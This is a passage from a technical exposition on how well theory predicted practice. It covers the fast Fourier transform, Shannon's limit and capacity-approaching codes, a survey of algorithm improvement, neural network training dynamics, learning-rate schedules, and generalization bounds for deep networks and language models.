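Many of the cases so far are famous because a program's behavior seemed to contradict a theorem. Correct predictions attract less attention, so a list of famous cases makes theory look less reliable than it is. The fast Fourier transform and error-correcting codes are two of theory's clearest successes.

### The fast Fourier transform

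A discrete Fourier transform converts n measurements of a signal, such as the air pressure at n moments, into the strengths of n frequencies. If the measurements are X[0] to X[n−1], the result for frequency k is

Y[k] = X[0] + X[1]·ω^k + X[2]·ω^(2k) + ... + X[n−1]·ω^((n−1)k),

where ω is the complex number e^(−2πi/n). Calculating all n sums directly takes about n² multiplications.

A fast Fourier transform (FFT) gets the same results from two transforms of half the length, one for the even-numbered measurements and one for the odd-numbered ones. If their results are E[k] and O[k], then

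Y[k] = E[k] + ω^k·O[k] and Y[k + n/2] = E[k] − ω^k·O[k].

Suppose the measurements are 5, 3, 1 and 7. Counting from zero, the even-numbered ones, 5 and 1, have the transform (6, 4), and the odd-numbered ones, 3 and 7, have the transform (10, −4). With ω = −i, the formulas give 16, 4 + 4i, −4 and 4 − 4i. Each product ω^k·O[k] is used twice, which halves the work, and the algorithm can split each half again. It takes log2(n) rounds of about n operations each, or about n·log2(n) operations in total. For n = 1,000,000, that is about 20 million operations instead of a trillion, or 50,000 times fewer.

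*Computation of the Fourier transform for a continuous integrable function via NFFT* (2026) reports running times for both methods on one desktop processor. The last column is the speedup that the operation counts predict.

| n | Direct | FFT | Measured speedup | n/log2(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.8 ms | 0.042 ms | 19 | 18 |
| 1,024 | 51 ms | 0.075 ms | 683 | 102 |
| 4,096 | 0.9 s | 0.18 ms | 4,895 | 341 |
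| 16,384 | 13 s | 0.69 ms | 18,355 | 1,170 |

From the first row to the last, the direct method's time grew by a factor of about 16,000, close to the 16,384 that n² predicts. The FFT's time grew by a factor of only 16, compared with a predicted 256, probably because a fixed startup time dominates short transforms. At the largest size, the FFT's speed advantage was 16 times what the operation counts predict. This may be partly because the direct method's operations are slow. In MIT's lecture *Fast Fourier Transform* (2026), storing the powers of ω in advance made a simple direct program three times faster.

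Other tests came closer to the predicted ratio. Rodríguez-Lara, Álvarez-Rios and Guzmán (2024), in *Numerical Solution Partial Differential Equations using the Discrete Fourier Transform*, measured a speedup of about 2,000 for n = 32,768, compared with the 2,185 predicted from operation counts.

Scaling the table's last row to n = 1,000,000 gives about 13 hours for the direct method and 60 milliseconds for the FFT. Actual FFT times at about this size depend heavily on the program. *Conformal Computing* (2008) reports that five FFT programs took between 0.143 and 18.4 seconds for n = 2^20 on the same SGI Origin 2000, an older supercomputer. Two of the slower programs slowed abruptly above a certain size, apparently because of memory.

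The asymptotic bound correctly ranked the two methods but did not help in choosing between FFT programs. In *Implementing FFTs in Practice*, Johnson and Frigo (2008) found their own library, FFTW, 5 to 40 times faster than a textbook program. Fewer arithmetic operations explain little of this difference, since the lowest known count was only about 25 percent below that of the 1965 algorithm. The gap widened above about 500,000 points, where the data no longer fit in the processor's L2 cache.

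The FFT avoids most of the problems in earlier cases. Its operation count depends only on the signal's length n, so its best and worst cases are about the same and an opponent can't slow it down by choosing the signal. Its hidden constant is also small. Carl Friedrich Gauss devised the method around 1805 for 12 measurements of an asteroid's path, and according to MIT it saves a factor of about 3.3 even at that size. Gauss never published it, and it became widely known only after James Cooley and John Tukey rediscovered it in 1965.

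### Shannon's limit and the codes that reached it

An error-correcting code adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can repair damage from noise. The code's rate is the number of message bits per transmitted bit. In 1948, Claude Shannon proved that a noisy channel has a capacity C with two properties:

- For any rate below C and any error probability above zero, some code with long enough blocks does at least that well.
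- At rates above C, no code can make errors arbitrarily rare.

Suppose a channel flips each bit independently with probability p. Its capacity is

C = 1 + p·log2(p) + (1 − p)·log2(1 − p).

If a channel flips each bit independently with probability p = 0.11, its capacity is almost exactly 0.5 message bits per transmitted bit. Long blocks can therefore carry every 1,000 message bits in slightly more than 2,000 transmitted bits with hardly any errors. Sending every bit three times and taking the majority uses 3,000 bits and still gets 3.4 percent of the message bits wrong.

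Shannon's noisy-channel coding theorem is an asymptotic existence result. Shannon showed that randomly chosen codes have a low average error probability, so at least one good code must exist. But a receiver using such a code would have to compare each received block with every possible message, and there are 2^1000 possible 1,000-bit messages. The theorem does not specify a code that a receiver can decode quickly, or guarantee that one exists.

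Engineers took 45 years to get close to the Shannon limit. In 1993, Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, which needed less than one decibel, or about 26 percent, more signal power than the theoretical minimum. In a turbo code, two simple decoders take turns improving each other's estimates of the message.

Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which Gallager had devised three decades earlier, later got closer. Each check requires a small group of bits to contain an even number of ones. If a group contains 1, 0 and an unreadable bit, the unreadable bit must be 1. When bits are noisy, the decoder passes probabilities back and forth between bits and checks until the probabilities settle.

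*On the design of low-density parity-check codes* (Chung, Forney and colleagues, 2001) presents a code with a threshold within 0.0045 decibels of the limit, or 0.1 percent in power. The threshold is an asymptotic figure that assumes infinitely long blocks. In simulations with blocks of 10 million bits, a somewhat simpler code came within 0.04 decibels of the limit.

Shorter blocks need a stronger signal. Richardson and Urbanke (2001) report that, with blocks of 10,000 bits and a rate of one half, an LDPC code requires about 1.4 decibels and a turbo code about 0.8, while the limit for that rate is about 0.2 decibels. But long blocks cause delay, since a connection carrying 10 million bits per second takes a second to deliver a block of 10 million bits.

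Third-generation mobile networks adopted turbo codes around 2000, about half a century after Shannon's theorem. LDPC codes entered the Wi-Fi standard in 2009 and the 5G standard in 2018. The theorem was right about what was possible and gave engineers a target, but it couldn't be used to predict when they would reach it. In 1960, nobody could have known from the proof whether practical codes would come close to the limit or the result would remain as impractical as the asymptotically fastest matrix multiplication algorithms.

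### A survey of 113 problems

Individual successes and failures don't establish how often asymptotic improvements outweigh their hidden constants. Sherry and Thompson (2021) studied this more systematically in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*. They took problems from 57 textbooks in 11 areas of computing and collected algorithms for them from more than 1,137 research papers. This gave 113 families of algorithms, one for each problem. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered its family's worst-case asymptotic bound.

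One family of algorithms finds the consecutive stretch of a list with the largest sum. The first, from 1977, took about n³ steps, and by 1982 another took about n. For a list of a million numbers, this is a trillion-fold reduction, compared with a gain of about 30,000 times from 30 years of better hardware, according to the Computing Community Consortium (2024).

That family is far from typical. Nearly half the families improved little or not at all, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, usually because a polynomial algorithm replaced an exponential one. For the rest, the improvement depended strongly on input size.

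| Input size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

These rates leave out constants, so Sherry and Thompson checked whether that mattered. Only 11 percent of the papers stated exact step counts, so they worked out most of the others from the published pseudocode. They managed this for the first and last algorithms in 65 percent of the families. For n = 1,000,000, step counts improved by nearly the same amount as the asymptotic bounds, so constants had not systematically grown as bounds improved.

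This is good evidence that algorithms with astronomical crossover sizes are exceptions. The evidence is weaker for the remaining 35 percent of families. Sherry and Thompson point out that complicated algorithms may have constants that are both larger and harder to work out, and they give matrix multiplication as an example.

The check also compares theoretical step counts rather than running times, so it misses the effects of caches. Worst-case bounds are of little use for predicting how algorithms such as the simplex method behave in practice, and the survey excludes approximate methods. The survey's result supports using asymptotic bounds to rank exact algorithms on large inputs, but a programmer with 1,000 items still has reason to measure running times.

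### Training at the edge of stability

The theorems' preconditions mostly held for the FFT and in the survey. Neural network training is a harder test because the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, doesn't satisfy the assumptions of the standard theory.

Gradient descent repeatedly moves a model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The step size η controls how far they move. For a single parameter x with loss a·x²/2, the curvature is a and each step multiplies x by 1 − η·a. If a is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so x jumps across the minimum and lands further away each time. With a = 20, a step size of 0.09 multiplies x by −0.8 and training converges. A step size of 0.11 multiplies it by −1.2, and after 50 steps x is about 9,000 times its starting value.

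A network's sharpness is the curvature of its loss in the most strongly curved direction in parameter space. For a quadratic loss, gradient descent with step size η diverges if the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Standard convergence proofs for other losses therefore assume that the sharpness stays below this limit.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness during training. In one experiment, they trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. The sharpness rose to 200. The parameters then began to oscillate with growing amplitude, as the quadratic theory predicts, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. But training did not diverge, and the loss kept falling, with many small rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above the limit.

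In another run, Cohen and colleagues lowered the step size partway through, which raised the limit from 200 to 300. The sharpness started climbing again and stopped at the new limit. They found the same pattern across a range of networks and tasks. Keeping the sharpness safely below the limit is possible but slow. In one comparison, training a network took 3,700 steps with a step size small enough to do this and 1,000 steps with a larger one.

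A loss with two parameters, (1 − x·y)²/2, shows how training can survive crossing the limit. It has a curved valley of minima where x·y = 1, and the sharpness at each minimum is x² + y². Let r be the current error, 1 − x·y. One step of gradient descent changes x² − y² to

(x² − y²)·(1 − η²·r²).

When the parameters swing across the valley, r becomes large. This shrinks the difference between x² and y², as long as η·r is not too large, and moves the parameters toward a flatter part of the valley. At the starting point x = 4 and y = 0.26, with η = 0.2, the sharpness is about 16, above the limit of 10. The loss climbs from 0.0008 to about 17 in seven steps, drops to 0.01 on the eighth, and then goes to zero at a point where the sharpness is 2.4.

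A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so gradient descent can't move to a flatter region. But the example doesn't explain why real networks end up so close to the limit. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed another simple function, for which the curvature does end just below the limit, and proved why. Work on broader explanations continued in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

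The quadratic theory thus correctly predicted where instability starts, but it was wrong about what happens next. It also predicted the limit for gradient descent with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. With momentum β, the theoretical limit rises to (2 + 2β)/η, and the measured sharpness leveled off there too.

These experiments calculated each step from all the training data. Developers almost always use a small random batch instead. The sharpness then does not settle at a fixed value, although step size and batch size still strongly affect it.

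### A convex bound that tracks language model training

Developers usually change the step size, or learning rate, during training. A common schedule, cosine, lowers it gradually along a curve. Another, warmup-stable-decay (WSD), keeps it constant after a short warmup, then lowers it to zero in a final cooldown, during which the loss drops suddenly. Developers found these schedules by experiment.

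*The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compared such schedules with a theorem about convex losses. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, which rules out separate valleys. Neural network losses are not convex.

The theorem bounds how far the final loss can be above the minimum. With the best learning rate, the bound after T steps is s·D·G/√T, where D is the distance from the starting point to the minimum, G is an upper limit on gradient size, and s depends on the schedule. For a constant learning rate, s is √(1 + H), where H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(T − 1) and grows like the logarithm of T. A cooldown over a fixed share of training removes this growth. At 50,000 steps, s is about 3.5 without a cooldown and about 2.7 with one over the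 last fifth of training.

Plotted over time, the limit looks much like the measured loss of a 210-million-parameter language model, including the sudden drop. The best learning rate it gives for cosine is also about twice the one for WSD, as experiments had found.

As with smoothed analysis, matching known results is weak evidence. The match here also depended on which theorem was used. A more common type of bound, which applies to the best loss reached so far instead of the final loss, did not resemble the measured curves. The drop was also clearly visible only if the gradients did not shrink toward zero.

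Schaipp and colleagues therefore used the theorem to make new predictions. Under the theorem, the best learning rate is D/G times a number that depends only on the schedule. Nobody knows D or G for a real model, but they cancel in the ratio of two schedules' best rates. The theorem predicts that the best rate for a schedule that declines throughout training is about twice (e^0.7 times) the best rate for a schedule with a 20 percent cooldown. In tests on a model with 124 million parameters, the best rates matched this ratio almost perfectly.

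They also used the theorem to extend training beyond its planned length, cutting the learning rate to 52.5 percent of its original value for a run twice as long and to 37.5 percent for one four times as long. This lowered the final loss by about 0.01 compared with leaving the rate alone, a gain that would otherwise have taken 6 to 7 percent more training. After the cut, however, the loss fell more slowly than the theorem suggested.

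Besides falsely assuming convexity, the theorem covers plain gradient descent with random batches, whereas the language models were trained with AdamW, which adjusts the step for each parameter separately. The theorem also concerns the loss being minimized, but the experiments measured loss on new text. The two losses are close when a model sees each training text only once. Otherwise, the gap between them is the subject of generalization bounds. Schaipp and colleagues write that they have no explanation for the match, though they cite work suggesting that network losses may be nearly convex in the regions that matter.

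### When to trust a theorem outside its preconditions

As with the bounds that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conclusion may be true even if a precondition is false. One reason to rely on such a conclusion is that someone can explain why the false precondition has little effect on it.

For LDPC codes, we can partly explain why predictions based on a false assumption held. *Design of Capacity-Approaching Irregular Low-Density Parity-Check Codes* (Richardson, Shokrollahi and Urbanke, 2001) analyzed decoding under the assumption that the network of bits and checks has no cycles. A cycle can return a bit's own message to it as if it were independent evidence. In a long random code, most bits have no short cycles nearby, so the assumption is nearly true for the first few rounds of decoding.

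It can hold for only a few rounds. If each bit belongs to three checks and each check covers six bits, the messages reaching a bit after seven rounds would have to come from 15 million different bits, which is more than a block of 10 million contains. Decoders working close to the limit run many more than seven rounds, so confidence in the later rounds comes from simulations.

The quadratic theory of gradient descent has a similar justification. A smooth loss is almost quadratic over a short enough distance, so it is reasonable to trust the theory about when swings begin to grow. Once the swings are large, the curvature changes along the way and this justification no longer applies. The theory failed there, as someone who knew its precondition could have suspected.

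The evidence that the learning-rate theorem applies to real models comes almost entirely from tests. The strongest test is of the predicted ratio of learning rates, because that prediction could easily have been wrong. But the language models tested had at most 210 million parameters, and many current models are more than a thousand times larger. The proof would cover models of every size if the loss were convex. Because it is not, the prediction has to be tested again on larger models.

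This is acceptable for choosing a learning rate, since developers watch the loss throughout training and a bad choice mostly wastes computing time. It would be a poor basis for ruling out a failure that happens once in a million runs. A few hundred tests would almost certainly pass whether or not the conclusion was true, and only a proof with true preconditions could make up for the missing evidence.

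## Generalization bounds for neural networks

Training lowers a neural network's error on the examples it learns from, but users need it to be right about new ones. A generalization bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data. For an image classifier with ten million weights, a textbook bound gives an upper limit of 1,400 percent on the error rate, while real classifiers of that size can misclassify fewer than 10 percent of new images.

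### Training error, test error and the i.i.d. precondition

A classifier's training error is the share of its training examples that it gets wrong. Its test error is the share of new examples it would get wrong in the long run, which developers estimate on examples they kept out of training. The difference between the two is the generalization gap.

Most bounds on the gap assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every training example and every new example is an independent random draw from the same distribution. Hospital scans violate this assumption if several of them show the same patient, or if the new scans come from a different hospital than the training scans.

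If n examples are drawn independently from the test distribution, the error of a single model chosen without using them is easy to bound. The chance that its error rate on those examples is more than ε below its test error is at most e^(−2nε²). For n = 50,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about 1 in 22,000.

This doesn't work for a trained model, because training picked it for its low error on those very examples. The usual solution is to cover every model that training could have picked. If there are N of them, the chance that at least one looks better than it is by more than ε is at most N·e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives a gap of at most

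√( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Ten million weights of 32 bits each have 2^320,000,000 possible combinations of values. With 50,000 training images, the bound on the gap is 47, or 4,700 percentage points.

### The VC dimension

VC theory, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, counts models as one if they label the data in the same way. The VC dimension of a class of models is the largest number of points that the models can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can label three suitably placed points with two labels in all 8 ways, but they cannot label any set of four points in all 16 ways, so their VC dimension is 3.

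For a class with VC dimension d, the gap between training and test error is at most about √(d/n), leaving out constants and logarithms, where n is the number of training examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that for neural networks, worst-case VC bounds grow at least as fast as the number of weights. If d equals the number of weights, a network with 10 million weights trained on 50,000 images has a bound of √200, or about 14. Error rates cannot exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous. Reducing it to 10 percentage points would take a billion images.

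Even small networks can have more weights than training examples. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 784 pixels. A network with 72 units in its first layer has 56,448 weights in that layer alone, more than the 55,000 images researchers commonly train on.

The VC bound has to be this large because it holds for every distribution of images and labels, including distributions from which nothing can be learned.

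### Training on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested standard networks on such data. They replaced every training label in the CIFAR-10 photographs with one chosen at random from the ten categories and left the training settings unchanged. The table shows the results without regularization (the usual measures against overfitting).

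| Network | Weights | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1.4 million | True | 100% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet | 1.4 million | Random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer | 1.2 million | True | 100% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer | 1.2 million | Random | 99.34% | 10.61% |

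The networks memorized the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only slightly longer. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2 percent of about a million random labels.

The Inception network's gap between training and test accuracy was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. The images, network and training method were the same in both cases. A bound that depends only on these must therefore allow a gap of 90 points even with true labels, so it cannot explain the much smaller gap there. This rules out explanations based on the VC dimension. It also rules out those based on uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one example can change a training method's result, because that measure ignores the labels too.

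One possible explanation for why neural networks generalize was that they behave like a much simpler class of models than their number of weights suggests. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that a simple class should have had a high training error on random labels, but the networks' training error was close to zero.

Regularization explained little of the difference. Randomly cropping the images and penalizing large weights raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75 to 89.05 percent. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularization can help but is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small gap between training and test accuracy.

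### Double descent

The VC dimension also gives the wrong idea of how test error changes as models grow. Textbooks used to describe a U-shaped curve, in which test error falls as a model gains parameters, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. In many experiments, the error falls again once the model is large enough to fit all its training data. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to this pattern, called double descent, in 2019, and Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues studied it in deep networks in 2020. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) traces it back at least to a 1989 paper by Manfred Opper and colleagues.

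Linear regression shows how this can happen. Suppose there are n = 100 training examples, each with d independent random features and a label containing noise of variance 1. If several solutions fit equally well, the method picks the one with the smallest weights. The noise increases the expected squared error on new examples by d/(n − d − 1) if d is below 99, and by n/(d − n − 1) if d is above 101.

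| Parameters d | Added error from noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 95 | 24 |
| 105 | 25 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

When the number of parameters d is close to 100, there is little choice of solution, and fitting the noise requires very large weights. With 1,000 parameters, many solutions fit the data perfectly, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise across all of them. The total error may fall less than the error caused by noise, because this solution can also miss part of the real pattern.

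The VC dimension rises throughout, so a bound based on it only gets worse. How well the method generalizes in this example depends on which of the perfect solutions it picks.

### Counting bits instead of weights

One can build a preference for some models into a bound. Before seeing the data, the theorist assigns each model h a prior probability P(h), with all the probabilities adding up to at most 1. Each model then gets the share δ·P(h) of the allowed failure probability, instead of an equal share. The same argument as before gives a gap of at most

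√( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that this bound reduces to the textbook one if every model has the same prior probability, 1/N. With unequal priors, the bound is tighter for models with higher prior probability. The bound still holds if the prior is badly chosen, but it is larger.

Compression bounds give short descriptions a high prior probability. A model that fits in a file of C bits gets a prior of roughly 2^(−C), so ln(1/P(h)) is at most C·ln 2 + 2·ln C. Wilson gives this procedure:

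1. Train a network by any method.
2. Compress it, and measure the compressed network's training error.
3. Measure the size of the file in bits.
4. Put both numbers into the bound.

If the compressed network takes up one kilobyte (8,000 bits) and there are 50,000 training images, the generalization gap is at most 24 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. The bound becomes vacuous at about 18 kilobytes. Ten million weights normally take up 40 megabytes, so a non-vacuous bound would require compressing the network by a factor of more than 2,000 without ruining its accuracy.

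Wilson cites a 2022 result by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who proved with 95 percent confidence that an image classifier with millions of weights had a test error of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10.

Unlike the VC bound, a compression bound distinguishes true labels from random ones. Fifty thousand random labels from ten categories contain about 166,000 bits. A network that has memorized them must contain that information too, so its file almost certainly can't be much smaller than 21 kilobytes, which is over the 18-kilobyte limit. True labels follow a pattern, so a much smaller file can be enough.

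### Dziugaite and Roy's PAC-Bayes bound

David McAllester introduced PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") in the late 1990s. They apply to a model drawn at random from a distribution instead of a single fixed model. If a whole region of weights works well, the weights don't need to be specified exactly, so describing them takes fewer bits.

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used this idea to get what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with more weights than training examples. They trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They then replaced each weight with a bell curve centered on its trained value, and adjusted the curves' centers and widths to minimize the bound. The resulting network draws new random weights from these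 curves for each prediction.

Let P be the prior distribution over weights, which they centered on the random values from before training, and let Q be the final distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples,

KL(ê ‖ e) ≤ ( KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(m/δ) ) / (m − 1).

Here ê is the average training error of networks drawn from Q, and e is their average test error. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. For two error rates, it is ê·ln(ê/e) + (1 − ê)·ln((1 − ê)/(1 − e)).

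For a network with 471,000 weights, KL(Q ‖ P) was 5,144, which makes the right-hand side about 0.094. The training error ê was 2.8 percent, so the largest test error e that satisfies the inequality is 16.1 percent.

| Network and labels | Weights | Test error of random-weight network | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, true labels | 471,000 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Two wide hidden layers, true labels | 2.4 million | 3.5% | 22.3% |
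| One hidden layer, random labels | 472,000 | 50.3% | 135% (vacuous) |

The second network has five times as many weights as the first, but its bound is only 6 points higher. The bound is vacuous for a network trained on random labels, as it should be, since that network is no better than guessing. But on true labels the bounds are at least about five times the measured error, and they apply to the random-weight networks rather than the ones that ordinary training produced.

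### The limits of uniform convergence

Other researchers looked for bounds on the original network. Many of these bounds replace the number of weights with a norm, which measures the size of the weights or how far they moved during training. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested several of them on five-layer networks trained on different numbers of MNIST images. Each doubling of the training set reduced the test error by a factor of about 1.35 but increased the bounds by a factor of about 1.6, because the norms grew with the amount of data. Training updated the weights after every image in these experiments, and the mismatch was smaller with larger batches.

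Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to uniform convergence, the technique behind almost all such bounds. It requires training error and test error to be close for every model in a class, given the same training sample. They proved that for some kinds of models this fails even if the class contains only models that training would produce, all with test error below a small ε. Even then, the best two-sided bound of this type on the gap between training and test error is at least 1 − ε.

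An experiment by Nagarajan and Kolter illustrates the reason. They trained a network on up to about 65,000 points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, to tell which sphere a point was on. The network did well on new random points. They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all the moved points, because its boundary bent slightly around each training point.

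On its own, the new set is as likely to be drawn at random as the original. A uniform convergence bound therefore has to cover this network paired with this set, even though the two would never occur together by chance. For that pair, the error on the set is close to 100 percent, while the test error is small.

The result applies to two-sided bounds, though Nagarajan and Kolter show that standard PAC-Bayes bounds have the same problem. It does not rule out good bounds for a compressed or otherwise simplified version of the network, which may be why the successful bounds had been of this kind.

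*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that if a model has more parameters than training examples, no bound calculated only from the training set and the trained model can be close to the test error for every training method and every distribution. This is itself a worst-case theorem, so a bound could still be close for the distributions people care about.

### Can the bounds rank networks?

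Even a bound that is far too large could be useful if it were lower for networks that generalize better. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this for about 40 measures, some from theorems and others from experiments. They chose three values for each of seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. Repetitions and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

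Each measure's score was its rank correlation with the generalization gap. A correlation of 1 means the measure always assigns the higher value to the network with the larger gap, 0 means it is unrelated to the gap, and −1 means it always reverses the order.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.25 |
| Bound from spectral norms | −0.54 |
| Path norm | 0.37 |
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of weights | 0.48 |

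The spectral-norm bound, which multiplies together a measure of each layer's strength, put about three in four pairs of networks in the wrong order. Sharpness, defined here as how little the weights can change before the training error rises noticeably, ordered about three in four pairs correctly.

However, an average can hide systematic failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments and scored each measure by its worst result under any type of change. None did better than chance, because for every measure there was some change to the settings after which it always predicted the wrong direction. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but none reliably predicted the effects of width and depth.

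More recent work has found the same weakness. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, report that slightly changing the learning rate, or switching to another variant of gradient descent, can reverse the trend in the path norm while barely affecting the network's performance.

### Bounds for large language models

The text used to train language models violates the independence assumption, because each token depends on the ones before it. Whole documents are closer to independent, but there are far fewer of them. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) that modern models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. To get the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, researchers treated documents as the examples and had to compress the models by a factor of more than 100, which ruined the quality of the text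 they generated.

Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, used tokens rather than documents as the data points. Their theorem allows each token to depend on the earlier ones. Since a training set has many more tokens than documents, much milder compression was enough to get non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B.

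The theorem now bounds the model's average loss on next tokens that are redrawn at each position in the training texts. The preceding text stays the same, and the new token is drawn from all the ways a writer might have continued it. The bound does not cover new documents or the quality of text the model generates.

Finzi and colleagues tightened the bound. For a version of the model with rounded weights, whose predictions are mixed with a small amount of random guessing, the loss is at most

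training loss + C·ln V + Σ·√C + √(2C) + rounding loss.

V is the number of different tokens, and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. C is the size of the rounded model divided by the number of training tokens, apart from a negligible term. C is about 0.1 with 3 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight, the ratio that makes the best use of computing power.

For a vocabulary of V = 50,000 tokens, Finzi and colleagues estimate that the bound adds about 1.8 nats per token to the training loss. A loss of x nats is equivalent to choosing among e^x equally likely tokens. A typical training loss of 2 therefore corresponds to about 7 tokens and the resulting bound of 3.8 to about 45, while random guessing corresponds to 50,000. The bound is far from vacuous, but a much worse model than the one people use would also satisfy it.

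Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion weights, but left out the largest because it no longer worked properly after its weights were rounded. The bound fell as the models grew. The inequality is a theorem, but the claim that the gap keeps shrinking with size also relies on measured trends, such as the decrease in Σ. The word "provably" in their title therefore does not fully apply to that claim. They acknowledge that they cannot explain why larger models are simple enough for the gap to shrink.

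Another approach counts the features a model uses instead of counting its weights. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives an upper bound of 14.84 bits per token on the loss of GPT-2 Small, just below the 15.62 bits that random guessing would give. The measured loss was 7.37 bits.

### Bounds on fine-tuning and on unmodified models

Bounds can be tighter if they only have to cover a small change to an existing model. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) studied models trained on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, such as mathematics and programming. They trained a teacher model without restrictions, trained a student to imitate it while changing very few parameters, and then rounded those parameters. On average, the student's changes compressed almost 15,000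 times better than the teacher's, and the student kept 84 to 97 percent of the teacher's performance.

If the change takes up 100 bits and there are 10,000 training problems, the theorem guarantees an accuracy within about 6 percentage points of the training accuracy, given enough sampled answers per problem. In the experiments, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percent of the measured accuracy.

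The bounded quantity is also more useful than loss per token, because it is the expected score on new problems, provided they come from the same distribution as the training problems. The base model serves as the prior, which must be chosen independently of the training problems. If the base model's internet training data had included those problems, the proof would not apply.

Prompts are also small, but a bound with a flat prior can still be vacuous for them. There are 50,000^50 possible 50-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so with 200 examples the bound on the generalization gap is 117 percentage points. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) obtains non-vacuous bounds with a more informative prior.

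Most of the useful bounds so far apply to a modified model. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) bound the original model's error by training a simple second model to imitate it. Wherever the original is wrong, either the second model is wrong too or the two disagree. If a compression bound shows that the second model's error is at most 10 percent, and the two models disagree on at most 5 percent of inputs, the original's error is at most 15 percent. Estimating the disagreement requires fresh examples, which can be unlabeled.

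### Did the classical theory fail?

Zhang and colleagues' paper persuaded many researchers that learning theory needed new foundations. The theory's best-known measures gave vacuous bounds, ranked networks in the wrong order and could not distinguish learning from memorizing. Wilson quotes a standard textbook's warning that models with zero training error typically generalize poorly, but image classifiers with zero training error can generalize well.

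Wilson argues that researchers were looking at the wrong part of the theory. PAC-Bayes and prior-weighted bounds are decades old, and they allow a huge class of models as long as the method prefers simple ones. Much simpler models also show the behavior that seemed mysterious in neural networks. A polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that grows with the power of each term, fits smooth data smoothly and can also fit pure noise. A Gaussian process, an older method, can perfectly fit CIFAR-10 images with partly random labels and still do reasonably well on new images.

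Wilson also cites experiments in which researchers drew random weights until a network fit its training data. These networks generalized about as well as trained ones. This suggests that weights that fit the training data and also work on new data are much more common than weights that fit only the training data, so training does not need a special way to find them.

The older theorems did not predict what happened, though Wilson is right that they are consistent with it. Anyone using a compression bound first has to train the network and see how far it compresses. The theorem does not imply that networks trained on photographs will be compressible, and Wilson lists why larger networks tend toward simpler solutions as an open question. The explanation also came after the success, as it did with smoothed analysis and the simplex method. Deep networks became dominant in image recognition after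 2012, and Dziugaite and Roy's bound followed in 2017.

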